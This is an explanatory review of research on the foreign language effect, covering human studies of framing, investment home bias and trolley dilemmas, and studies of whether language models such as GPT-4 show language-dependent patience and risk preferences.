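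In these experiments the language could change from one trial to the next, so participants may never have settled into thinking in the foreign one. An earlier study by the same researchers found that switching languages can itself reduce the framing effect. German speakers showed the effect on the disease problem in both their native and a foreign language, but it was smaller when the instructions and the problem were in different languages.

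Milczarski and colleagues used gambles that were worth the same on average as a guaranteed payment, so a person indifferent to risk should take about half of them. They described the odds in phrases such as "very likely" because people often think about numbers in their native language even when reading another one. In a first test, Polish speakers understood 13 of 29 such phrases differently in English, some as higher odds and some as lower, and the average difference between the languages was 2 percentage points. In the main experiment, 281 people gambling for real money took about half the gambles in either language. Since they weren't risk averse in Polish, the experiment couldn't show whether English reduces risk aversion, but it does suggest that using a foreign language doesn't make people reckless. The researchers forgot to upload their preregistration for this experiment and advised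 readers to treat the analysis as exploratory.

In everyday decisions the odds are usually unknown. Del Maschio, Bellini and colleagues (2025), in *Boundaries of the foreign language effect under conditions of uncertainty*, tested 339 Italian speakers, half of them in English. In one problem, an oil company could keep relying on a familiar source of income that might decline or look for a better one. Participants also read two moral dilemmas in which the outcomes either "will" or "might" happen. Neither the language nor the uncertainty changed people's choices overall. The lack of an effect from "might" is less informative, because some participants may not have noticed how uncertain the outcomes were.

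The failure to replicate a result on mistaken judgments of cause is more striking. In Díaz-Lago and Matute's original experiments, participants saw a series of patients who had or hadn't taken a medicine and learned whether each one recovered. Patients recovered equally often with or without the medicine, so it did nothing, but people tend to credit the medicine anyway when most patients recover. Participants gave it less credit when they did the task in a foreign language. The difference was very large in one experiment (d = 1.4) and large in the other (d = 0.8), but both compared groups of 20 people or fewer. A preregistered replication with 220 Italian speakers, half of whom did the task in English, found no such reduction.

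### Investing at home

The best recent evidence for the effect comes from a study of home bias, the tendency of investors to prefer companies from their own country. Barokas, Danziger and Riff (2025), in *Foreign language mitigates home bias*, recruited 398 native Hebrew speakers in Israel with degrees in fields such as economics and engineering. Each participant divided 200 shekels borrowed from the experimenters between a single stock and a safe asset, twelve times. Half saw a stock from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, and half one from an Estonian company, Hario Elekter. All saw the same past returns, which were actually Elbit's. One in five participants received the money they had made.

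In Hebrew, people put 65 percent of their money into the Israeli stock, compared with 55 percent for the Estonian one. In English, they put in 60 and 59 percent. The study was preregistered, and home bias appeared in all four quarters of the simulated year in Hebrew but in none in English. The reduction is less certain than these results suggest, because its p-value was 0.023 in a one-sided test, which is about 0.046 in a two-sided test.

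Barokas and colleagues suggest that people in the Hebrew group relied on how familiar a stock felt and how easy its name was to read. These impressions predicted investment in the Hebrew group but not in the English group. However, the researchers had not preregistered this explanation. Hebrew is closely tied to Israel, so it may instead have acted as a cultural cue that made an Israeli company more attractive. Testing native English-speaking Americans who have learned Hebrew would help to separate these explanations. When investing in Hebrew, they should favour American stocks less if the effect comes from using a foreign language, and find Israeli stocks more attractive if Hebrew is a cultural cue.

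### When a foreign language makes decisions worse

*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* argues that using a foreign language improves decisions when emotion causes a bias, but can make them worse when feelings and social norms support good judgment. For example, people judge queue-jumping or a serious crime less harshly in a foreign language.

Research on cheating has had mixed results. In one common task, participants roll a die in private and receive more money for reporting higher numbers. Some experiments found less cheating in a foreign language, while another found no consistent difference. Other research found that people cheated more in a foreign language when cheating threatened their image, and less when it made them look clever.

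Weaker feelings can also help or harm decisions about health. Chinese speakers judged illnesses such as flu and breast cancer to be less severe and easier to treat when they read about them in English, which might make someone slower to see a doctor. In Hong Kong, however, vaccine information in English made people more willing to be vaccinated than the same information in Chinese. The researchers attributed this to greater trust in the English version. That trust could come from the reputation of English in Hong Kong, in which case another foreign language might not have the same effect.

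The review's rule fits many results, but it is hard to use for prediction because it requires knowing whether emotion is helping or misleading people. In one experiment, Italians judged nuclear power less risky and more beneficial when they read about it in English. Whether their judgments improved depends on how dangerous nuclear power is, which the experiment didn't address.

### What separates the successes from the failures

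The review concludes that effects are stronger when a task is emotional and depends on language, and mostly absent when it relies on numbers or logic. Winskel and colleagues tested part of this in 2016 with Thai speakers who had learned English. The framing effect was smaller in English for the disease problem and for a written story about a financial crisis, but not for gambles with pie charts. Because the financial story was less emotional than the disease problem, the researchers concluded that rich language matters more than strong emotion.

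This comparison does test whether the task matters, although the pie charts and the stories differed in more than the amount of text. But the amount of text doesn't explain all the results. The 2021 framing studies used a full written story and found no effect, while Barokas and colleagues found one in a task that was mostly percentages and a graph.

Researchers have also varied emotion deliberately. In *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making*, Vives, Aparici and Costa (2018) studied outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out, and the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Using a foreign language affected neither, even when the material was emotional. They suggested that a foreign language affects a bias only when emotion causes the bias, not whenever emotion is present. This explanation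 fits their results, but they proposed it after seeing them.

Experiments with real payments had mixed results. The effect appeared in Keysar's coin tosses and in the Israeli investment study, but not in Korn's laboratory or in the Polish gambles. None of these experiments assigned some people to real payments and others to imaginary ones, so none directly tested whether real money changes the effect.

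The most common explanation for failures, including those of 2021, is that people who are proficient in a language and use it daily find it less foreign. Both meta-analyses found that proficiency made no reliable difference, though Circi and Russo tested it only for moral decisions. These tests were weak because they compared the average proficiency of whole samples, and most people had rated their own ability. Experimenters can't assign fluency at random, but they could measure it with a proper language test and record in advance how they expect it to affect the result. Del Maschio and colleagues did use an objective test, and found that participants' language background influenced their choices in English, but in complicated ways that often contradicted existing theories.

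Similarity between the two languages mattered in Circi and Russo's analysis, but again only for moral decisions. No comparable test exists for risk. Costa's results give reason to doubt that similarity matters there, since the framing effect fell at least as much with Arabic and Hebrew, which are related, as with Spanish and English.

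## Moral dilemmas in a foreign language

Most experiments on the foreign language effect have dealt with moral dilemmas, and many of them use a story in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In the *switch* dilemma, you can divert the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one man. In the *footbridge* dilemma, you are on a bridge over the track beside a very large stranger, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge. Acting kills one person and saves five in both dilemmas, but most people would pull the switch and most would not push the man.

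Psychologists call the decision to sacrifice one person *utilitarian*, because utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences. They call the refusal *deontological*, because deontology holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they do more good than harm. These labels describe the answer, not the reason for it, so someone who would push the man may not particularly care about the other five.

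### Who would push the man

In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) predicted that more people would choose to push the man in a foreign language, because they expected the thought of pushing someone to be less upsetting. There was also some reason to expect the opposite, since earlier research had found that people approve fewer sacrifices when their minds are busy with something else, and reading a foreign language takes effort. Participants in the first experiment read only the footbridge dilemma, while those in the second read both dilemmas.

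| Experiment | Native language | Foreign language | Participants | Would push, native | Would push, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Korean | English | 80 | 0% | 7.5% |
| 1 | English | Spanish | 112 | 28% | 44% |
| 1 | English | French | 107 | 20% | 33% |
| 1 | English or Spanish | Hebrew | 18 | 10% | 75% |
| 2 | Spanish | English | 397 | 19% | 47% |
| 2 | English | Spanish | 328 | 18% | 40% |

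Overall, the share willing to push was higher in the foreign language, rising from 20 to 33 percent in the first experiment (φ = 0.15) and from 18 to 44 percent in the second (φ = 0.28). The odds of pushing were about 2 and 3.6 times as high. The Hebrew group was too small for its figures to mean much, but without it the share in the first experiment still rose from 21 to 31 percent.

The second experiment tested Spanish and English as both native and foreign languages. Native Spanish speakers pushed less often in Spanish than in English, the opposite of what we would expect if Spanish had made people think of a culture that puts the group first. As in Costa's framing experiments in Barcelona, everyone in a classroom used the same language, so differences between classes could have affected the results. But the gap between languages was more than 20 percentage points in both groups, which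 is a lot to attribute to differences between classes.

Random answers can't explain the result either. To raise the share who push from 18 to 44 percent, about four in five people would have to answer at random, which would also lower the share willing to pull the switch from 81 percent to about 56. That share was 80 percent in the foreign language. Costa and colleagues thought the switch dilemma showed no effect because it is less emotional, but they acknowledged that there was little room for an increase because so many people already chose to pull the switch.

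People reading in a foreign language might also imagine foreigners on the track and mind their deaths less. Hayakawa's University of Chicago dissertation describes an experiment in which Spanish speakers were told whether the people in the story were Spanish or American. The participants were more willing to push in English than in Spanish in both cases.

### More concern for outcomes or less for rules

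People who choose to push the man in the footbridge dilemma may care more about saving five lives, or less about the rule against killing. Their choice doesn't show which, because both motives lead to the same answer. In *Thinking more or feeling less?* (2017), Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues tried to separate the two motives with process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski had adapted to moral dilemmas.

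The method uses pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a police officer could torture a captured bomber to find his remaining explosives. In the *incongruent* version, the bombs may injure many people, so concern for outcomes favours torture but a moral rule forbids it. In the *congruent* version, the bombs only spray nearby objects with paint, so concern for outcomes and the moral rule both count against torture.

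The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability U. In those cases the person rejects the harm in the congruent version and accepts it in the incongruent one. When outcomes don't decide, the rule does so with probability D, and the person rejects the harm in both versions. In the remaining cases the person accepts it in both. This gives two equations:

share of congruent harms rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

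share of incongruent harms rejected = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U. Dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose a student judges ten pairs in her native language and rejects all ten congruent harms and six of the incongruent ones. Her U is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and her D is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. In a foreign language she rejects only four of the incongruent harms. The table shows two ways this could happen.

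| | Congruent harms rejected | Incongruent harms rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Foreign language, more concern for outcomes | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Foreign language, less concern for rules | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

She accepts six sacrifices in both foreign-language cases. Only her answers about pointless harm show which motive changed.

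Hayakawa and her co-authors ran six experiments with 1,277 native speakers of German, English or Spanish. On average, participants gave less weight to both rules (D, d = 0.24) and outcomes (U, d = 0.25) in the foreign language. Hayakawa concluded that people accept more sacrifices in a foreign language because their feelings are weaker, rather than because they think more carefully.

That conclusion goes beyond the results, since D measures how often people follow a rule, not what they feel. More seriously, people were no more willing to accept sacrifices in the incongruent dilemmas when using a foreign language (d = 0.01), so the experiments did not reproduce the effect they were meant to explain. Hayakawa suggests that judging congruent and incongruent dilemmas side by side may have changed how people answered.

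If answers to the incongruent dilemmas didn't change, the equations imply that the drops in U and D came from the congruent ones. People accepted more harm that did little good. They may have cared less about the rule, or they may have missed the detail that made the harm pointless, such as the paint. Missing such details would hardly change the answers to the incongruent dilemmas, where people were already split roughly evenly. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that random answers to about one dilemma in six would lower both U and D by about as much as the experiments found.

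The participants had passed a reading test and reported failing to understand less than 2 percent of the dilemmas, so they were probably not guessing outright. But the two versions of a dilemma look similar, and a reader can miss a detail without realising it. Hayakawa attributed the drop in U to the effort of reading a foreign language. In two of the three experiments with a reliable drop, the drop was larger among less fluent participants.

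Peressotti, Pianezzola and colleagues (2024), in *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological*, repeated the test with 608 Italians, who answered in Italian, English or Venetian. D fell from 0.74 in Italian to 0.69 in English, and from 0.77 in Italian to 0.70 in Venetian. Neither U nor willingness to accept sacrifices changed reliably. Missed details are a less likely explanation for the Venetian result, because those participants scored 94 percent on a language test and most had learned Venetian before the age of five. However, D was lower among less proficient speakers of either language.

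A dilemma without a greater good also helps separate the motives. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, asked German speakers about someone short of money who finds a rich person's wallet and considers keeping the cash. Those who read the story in English rated keeping it as more acceptable than those who read it in German (2.4 against 1.9 on a 7-point scale). Keeping the cash helps only the finder, so concern for the greatest number can't explain the difference. However, the experiment had only 72 participants, and the difference was barely statistically significant.

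### The replication record

Geipel and colleagues also found the footbridge effect in three samples. Among Italian students, 13 percent found pushing acceptable in Italian, compared with 40 percent in English or German. Among Chinese students, 10 percent found it acceptable in Chinese, compared with 22 percent in English. The German speakers rated pushing as more acceptable in English too. Combining the three studies gave a medium effect for the footbridge dilemma (d = 0.52) and no reliable effect for the switch dilemma (d = 0.11).

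Larger collections of studies give smaller average effects. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples totaling 9,672 people. The effect was 0.32 standard deviations in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, and a non-significant 0.11 in impersonal ones, such as the switch. A second meta-analysis, *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022), also confirmed the effect in footbridge dilemmas and found fewer utilitarian choices among more proficient speakers. Later researchers cite an odds ratio of 1.64 from this meta-analysis. If 20 percent of people would push the man in their native language, that ratio implies that 29 percent would in a foreign one.

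The link with proficiency may explain some of the failures. *Meanness trumps language* reports no effect among people who had spoken both languages since early childhood (odds ratio 0.96, 95 percent confidence interval 0.78 to 1.18). *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (2024), a review of 57 studies, concludes that proficiency affects answers to personal dilemmas but rarely to impersonal ones. The order in which people learned their languages seems to matter less. In *The moral Foreign Language effect beyond the L2*, people who spoke at least three languages judged moral scenarios similarly in their second and third.

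The strongest challenge comes from *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026), a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the study plan before the researchers collected data. In Study 1, 150 Americans who had grown up speaking only English judged 24 dilemmas in English or Spanish. They answered quickly and rated their certainty, then answered again with no time limit and rated it again.

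Language made no difference to the quick decisions (odds ratio 0.98, confidence interval 0.70 to 1.38), and its effect was no larger for personal dilemmas than for impersonal ones. But people were less confident in Spanish, with final ratings averaging 5.3 out of 7 compared with 5.7 in English, a difference of nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. They also spent longer reconsidering in Spanish (about 17 seconds compared with 9), and their odds of changing an answer were 2.2 times as high.

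In Study 2, 121 people responded to the dilemmas that Hayakawa had used for process dissociation. Language had no significant effect on D, U or confidence, though people whose Spanish was weaker were less confident. Hu and colleagues took the lack of effect on D and U as a further reason to doubt the moral effect. But they estimated that D fell by 0.05, the same drop that Peressotti and colleagues had found for English with a much larger sample. Study 2 was probably too small to detect a change of that size, so it hardly contradicts the earlier result.

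The null result for decisions in Study 1 is harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues planned their sample size to detect an odds ratio of 1.64, and they cite six other papers that found no effect and four that found the opposite effect. They suspect that journals have favoured positive results, which would make the published averages too high. However, their participants had started Spanish at an average age of about 7, whereas the English speakers in Costa's second experiment had started at 12. Judging 24 dilemmas twice may also make people answer more consistently than they would after reading a single story.

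### Compared with risky choice

The moral effect is somewhat better supported than the effect on risky choice, at least when people who learned a language in school read a single footbridge dilemma. Several laboratories have found it with different language pairs, including both Spanish speakers using English and English speakers using Spanish. In the preregistered 2021 study of 503 English speakers, using Spanish changed their answers to a moral dilemma but did not reduce the framing effect. The moral effect is much less reliable when people judge a long series of dilemmas, and its true size may be well below the published average of roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

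The two effects sometimes occur together. Dylman and Samuel (2026), in *Does linguistic similarity matter in the foreign language effect in decision making*, tested both the disease problem and a moral dilemma, and found an effect on both in Swedish but on neither in English. But they compared native speakers of each language with people who had learned it later, so the groups also differed in background.

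The human results suggest predictions for any reasoner with a stronger and a weaker language, including a language model trained mostly on English. In its weaker language, whichever language that is, it should be more willing to push the man in the footbridge dilemma but no more willing to pull the switch in the trolley dilemma. The difference between its languages should shrink as its command of the weaker one improves. In a process dissociation analysis, the deontological parameter (D) should be lower in the weaker language, and the utilitarian parameter (U) should not be higher.

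Testing both dilemmas matters because a reasoner that makes more mistakes in its weaker language would also push the man more often. Suppose that in its stronger language it pushes him 20 percent of the time and pulls the switch 80 percent of the time. If using the weaker language affected only pushing, with an odds ratio of 1.64, the reasoner would push 29 percent of the time and still pull the switch 80 percent of the time. If it instead answered at random 30 percent of the time, it would also push 29 percent of the time, but it would pull the switch only 71 percent of the time.

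## GPT's choices between sooner and later rewards in 22 languages

In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) tested Keith Chen's savings hypothesis on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported that both models were more patient in weak-FTR languages, as Chen had found in people. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the study is now useful mainly as an early test of this kind and as an example of how hard the results are to interpret.

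### Tokens now or more tokens later

Goli and Singh told each model to assume it was a survey participant earning tokens, which stood in for money to avoid differences in currency. They asked it to choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The larger reward came 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months after the smaller one, and its size was calculated using one of seven yearly interest rates between 5 and 200 percent. At 50 percent, for example, the model could have 1,000 tokens in a month or 1,500 in 13 months. Even the sooner reward was a month away, to keep the special appeal of immediate money from affecting the choice.

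Goli and Singh gave the models these 63 choices in 22 languages, using GPT to translate the questions from English. By Chen's classification, ten of the languages were weak-FTR (Danish, Estonian, Finnish, German, Indonesian, Japanese, Malay, Mandarin, Norwegian and Swedish) and twelve were strong-FTR (Arabic, Bengali, English, French, Hindi, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese). GPT-3.5 answered each question 100 times, and GPT-4, which cost about 30 times as much, answered each 10 times. Models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so the sooner reward was listed first in only half of the trials.

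The models sometimes replied that an AI has no preferences. To prevent this, the researchers wrote a sentence in which the model agreed to pick one of the options, and placed it before every question as the model's own reply. In a further experiment, they told GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its decision before choosing.

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 percent of the time and GPT-4 chose it 16 percent of the time. GPT-4's rate was 34.5 percent when it explained itself first. Without explanations, both models chose the later reward least often in Russian (6.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 4.9 percent for GPT-4) and most often in Malay (37.2 and 29 percent).

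GPT-3.5's answers are hard to describe as preferences. It was about as willing to wait for 5 percent interest as for 200 percent. It seemed to compare the dates first and use the amounts only when the dates were the same. Goli and Singh call this pattern *lexicographic*, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match. But even when both rewards arrived on the same date, GPT-3.5 took the larger one only 74 percent of the time, so in about a quarter of those trials it chose fewer tokens without getting them any sooner.

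### Estimating a discount rate

GPT-4 did wait more often when the interest rate was higher, so Goli and Singh estimated a discount rate for it. They used the usual formula for a reward's present value, V, and called the yearly discount rate δ. They then assumed that GPT-4 chose the sooner reward with probability

P(sooner) = V_sooner^(1/μ) / (V_sooner^(1/μ) + V_later^(1/μ))

The second parameter, μ, measures noise. If μ is close to zero, the model nearly always picks the reward with the higher present value, and if it is very large, the model picks each reward about half the time. Suppose δ is 1.83 (183 percent a year) and the choice is between 1,000 tokens in a month and 2,000 in 13 months. The later reward's present value is then about 71 percent of the sooner one's. The model would choose the later reward about 3 percent of the time with μ at 0.1, and about 33 percent with μ at 0.5. Goli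 and Singh looked for the values of δ and μ that made GPT-4's actual choices most probable.

They did this for each language, then for the pooled weak-FTR languages and the pooled strong-FTR languages. The table shows the present value of 1,000 tokens due in a year, calculated from the midpoint of each pooled interval.

| Languages and method | 95% interval for δ | Midpoint | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
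| Weak-FTR, choice only | 1.715 to 1.948 | 1.83 | 353 tokens |
| Strong-FTR, choice only | 1.948 to 2.210 | 2.08 | 325 tokens |
| Weak-FTR, explanation first | 1.206 to 1.367 | 1.29 | 437 tokens |
| Strong-FTR, explanation first | 1.301 to 1.470 | 1.39 | 419 tokens |

The human studies that Goli and Singh cite all estimated rates below 100 percent. Two Danish studies estimated 25 and 28 percent, which would make the 1,000 tokens worth about 800 or 780 today. GPT-4 therefore looked far less patient than people, and this gap was much larger than the difference between the two groups of languages. Asking for an explanation also lowered the rate by more than 0.5 in both groups, while the groups differed by only 0.25 without explanations and 0.10 with them.

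Under this formula, δ is the interest rate at which the model would choose each reward half the time. The estimate of 208 percent for strong-FTR languages is a problem because it is above the highest rate GPT-4 was offered, 200 percent. It therefore depends on the assumed shape of the formula as well as on the model's choices.

### Did GPT-4 reproduce a human pattern?

Goli and Singh concluded that GPT might capture real differences between languages, but they warned against using it to measure people's preferences directly. The intervals give the first point some support. Without explanations, the two 95 percent intervals only touch, which usually indicates a difference that chance would rarely produce (p is about 0.006 if the estimates are independent). With explanations, the intervals overlap, and the same rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.10.

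But these calculations ignore any quirks of individual languages. GPT-4 gave 630 answers in Malay, and all of them could reflect one oddity of Malay or of its translation. Pepinsky's objection to survey research on language applies here too, because a comparison of grammars has a sample of only 22 languages. The number of independent cases is even smaller, since several of the languages are closely related and six of the ten weak-FTR ones come from northern Europe.

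The objection matters most for GPT-3.5, which chose the later reward 2.8 percentage points less often in strong-FTR languages, a difference Goli and Singh report as highly significant. But how often it chose the later reward ranged over 30 points across the languages. With that much variation, a rough calculation suggests that ten languages picked at random would differ from the other twelve by nearly 3 points on average.

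The order of the languages also changed considerably with the model and the method. Goli and Singh expected some change when GPT-4 had to explain its answers, but they were concerned that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed on identical questions. To check whether the word "token" mattered, they offered GPT-4 dollars in English and kroner in Danish instead of tokens. The discount rates were 1.19 in English and 1.29 in Danish, so GPT-4's choices were now slightly less patient in Danish, the weak-FTR language. The difference could easily be due to chance, and two languages are too few to settle the matter, but this version of the task was closest to the human studies.

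It is also not entirely clear which human pattern GPT is supposed to match. Goli and Singh write that many researchers have demonstrated a link between weak-FTR languages and patience, but one paper they cite for this, Boroditsky (2001), was about the order of months and did not measure patience. Keller (2024) found no consistent link between tense and patience among nearly 3,500 students in Hungary, whose language allows either the present or the future tense for future events. *The common problem of bad controls* reanalysed one of three recent articles that had reported effects of tense, and found that the effect became smaller and lost significance after a statistical correction. If the human pattern is not real, a model that shows it did not learn it from human behaviour.

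### Where the difference could come from

GPT-4 may have learned the difference from ordinary text. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) argues that training makes language models implicit models of humans. If people who write in German recommend saving more often than people who write in Russian, a model could choose later rewards more often in German even if grammar had no effect. German text might, for instance, contain more advice about pensions.

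GPT-4's written explanations give some idea of what it associated with waiting in each language. Goli and Singh translated them into English and used a program to group words that tend to occur together. The explanations had three main themes: risk and uncertainty, other ways to invest the tokens, and urgent needs. Risk came up about 21 percent less in strong-FTR languages, and investment about 14 percent more. Goli and Singh suggest that attitudes to risk may explain the difference in patience.

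However, GPT-4 wrote more about risk in the languages where it chose later rewards more often. This is odd, because a person who dwells on the risk that a reward will never arrive should be less willing to wait for it. Robertson and colleagues suspect that strong-FTR languages make the future seem less certain, which would make their speakers less willing to wait. So even if GPT-4 and human speakers differ across languages in the same direction, the reasons are probably different.

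The models may also have learned Chen's hypothesis itself. It had circulated in journals and on blogs for about a decade when Goli and Singh ran their tests, and researchers still repeat it. *Does cross-modal discounting generalize to non-WEIRD cultures?* (2025), for example, says there is "substantial evidence" linking strong-FTR languages to valuing the future less. A model trained on many such sentences might associate German with patience whether or not Germans are patient. Its agreement with Chen would then come from his paper, and treating it as new evidence would count the same study twice.

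Models absorb what economists think. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of leading economists on 885 propositions. The models mostly agreed with the experts' consensus, but this depended on how densely the training data covered a topic. Stating an opinion about economics is different from acting on it, however. Goli and Singh's questions mentioned neither grammar nor saving habits, so the model would have had to apply the claim unprompted. The risk that a model is repeating what it read in training has grown since then, because their own study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?*, appeared in *Marketing Science* in 2024. Newer models may have learned from it that GPT is supposed to be more patient in German.

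The difference could also come from the translations. The English options read "Receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now", which contains no future tense. A translator might keep that form or change it to "you will receive" or "you receive", and these choices could vary by language. The word "token" can also suggest a voucher, a cryptocurrency or a gambling chip. "Chip" is one of the twenty most typical words in the theme of risk and uncertainty, although the English instructions never mention chips. Some of the translations had probably turned the tokens into gambling chips, which may be why GPT-4 wrote about risk.

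A bad translation could also make a model look patient by causing it to answer at random. Suppose GPT-4 chooses the later reward 5 percent of the time when the question is clear. If a bad translation made half of its answers random, that figure would rise to 27.5 percent, close to the figure for Malay. The noise parameter should account for some of this, but it assumes that mistakes are rare when one reward is much better than the other, and a garbled question can cause mistakes even then.

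### Telling the explanations apart

Translation is the easiest of these to check. Researchers could have several people independently translate the questions into each language, using a real currency, and compare the answers across translations into the same language. If the answers to two German versions differ as much as the answers in German and French do, the gap between German and French is little evidence that language affects the choices.

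There is good reason to expect large variation between languages, since rewording a question within English can greatly change a model's answers. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, asked five models to decide for a user whether to wait an hour for up to $25. With two wordings, Mistral Large 3 required an average payment of $9 to $18, depending on the user's continent. With a third wording that meant the same thing, it required $25 in all 193 countries. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* also found that models' choices between sooner and later rewards depend on how the researcher presents them.

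Researchers could test the role of tense by repeating Angerer and colleagues' German experiment on a model, wording the same offer in the present tense and in the future tense. If the model chooses the later reward equally often in both, a translator's choice of tense can't explain the difference between languages.

To tell whether a model's choices reflect ordinary text or published claims, researchers could test languages where Chen's classification and everyday usage disagree, as they may in Italian. A model that had learned from ordinary Italian might be more patient in Italian than in other strong-FTR languages, while one that had learned from the published claims should be about as patient in Italian as in French. Researchers could also ask the model, in English, how a German speaker and a French speaker would choose. A difference would show that the model associates patience with the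 names of the languages, but it could have learned this from the stereotype of thrifty Germans as easily as from Chen.

The most convincing test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to train two small models on the same text, but remove every document that mentions the hypothesis from one model's training data. If that model's choices still differed between languages, it could not have learned the difference from the published claim.

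### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 22-language experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, which gave models a large international survey that measures patience and five other preferences. It described each of about 70,000 real respondents to the model, including their age, sex and country, and asked it to answer in the local language as that person would. The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. It also ran the whole survey in English on one of the seven, GPT-4o-mini.

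Among the human respondents, a country's average patience was correlated with the FTR class of its language (0.33 in absolute value). None of the eight sets of simulated answers reproduced this. Three had a weaker correlation, of about 0.22, in the opposite direction. One of these was GPT-4o-mini's set in local languages, but the correlation vanished when GPT-4o-mini answered in English. The simulated people were the same in both cases, so the language of the questions may have caused the correlation. This is weak evidence, because a correlation of that size among about 74 countries is only borderline significant. A programming error also discarded GPT-4o-mini's answers of zero on some questions in the local-language survey.

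Some newer models don't show GPT-4's extreme impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave versions of Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between sooner and later sums. It used the same formula as Robertson and colleagues, in which a higher k means less patience. Claude and Gemini both had a k of 0.0016 per day, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people who took the questionnaire in an earlier study. At these rates, $1,000 in six months is equivalent to about $780 now for the two models and about $300 for the people.

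By that standard, even GPT-4 was patient. At the discount rate Goli and Singh found for GPT-4 in weak-FTR languages, the same sum would be worth about $590. Human discount rates vary enormously with the questionnaire, so whether a model seems more or less patient than people depends heavily on which people and questions a researcher uses for the comparison.

Some newer models may not have a stable discount rate to compare. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money for waiting. Most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not become steadily more willing to wait as waiting became a better deal. A single rate for each language would hide this. *EconEvals* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating a rate only for models whose choices are consistent enough. It also states an interest rate in some questions and checks whether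 the model can apply it, so that poor arithmetic isn't mistaken for impatience.

Other recent studies vary who or where the user is instead of the language. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when told to focus on the future, but only partly adapted their choices to different identities and places. In a study by He and colleagues, all five models required more money for making Europeans wait than for making Africans wait. A country's average income explained these differences much better than its people's measured patience did. Both studies suggest that a model may respond to a language as a sign of where the user lives, and so of how much money the user has. However, *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) did change the language, and the payment that models required for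 waiting rose sharply in languages such as French and Dutch without any clear relation to the cost of living.

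## Simulated risk attitudes and prices in different languages

Goli and Singh had no human answers to compare with GPT's. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied risk instead of patience and compared each simulated answer with a real person's. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini matched respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing less closely when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

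### Simulated gamblers in four cities

The human answers came from earlier surveys of 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 taxi drivers in Dhaka and 145 people in Nanjing. Each person made nine or ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Song and colleagues told the models a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked them to choose as that person would. They asked each question three times and kept the majority answer.

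They then estimated risk aversion with a standard formula for how much a person values a prize of x:

U(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

Someone with an r of 0 judges a lottery only by its expected value. The higher r is, the less each extra unit of money matters to them, and the more attractive the safer lottery becomes. The table gives the average r. Song and colleagues used Chinese prompts only for Hong Kong and Nanjing.

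| City | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | – | 0.641 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | – | 0.802 | – |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

In Nanjing, the safer lottery paid 2 or 1.6, and the riskier one paid 3.85 or 0.1. The chance of the higher prize, p, was the same in both and rose from 10 to 100 percent in steps of 10. According to the formula, a person with an r below 1 prefers the riskier lottery when

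p × 3.85^(1 − r) + (1 − p) × 0.1^(1 − r) > p × 2^(1 − r) + (1 − p) × 1.6^(1 − r)

With the real respondents' average r of 0.130, a typical respondent would choose the riskier lottery when p is above 49 percent, which is the case in six of the ten choices. With GPT-4o's r, a simulated respondent would choose it when p is above 58 percent in English (five choices) and above 79 percent in Chinese (three choices). At p = 70 percent, the riskier lottery is worth 2.73 on average and the safer one 1.88, but the simulated respondent in Chinese would still choose the safer one.

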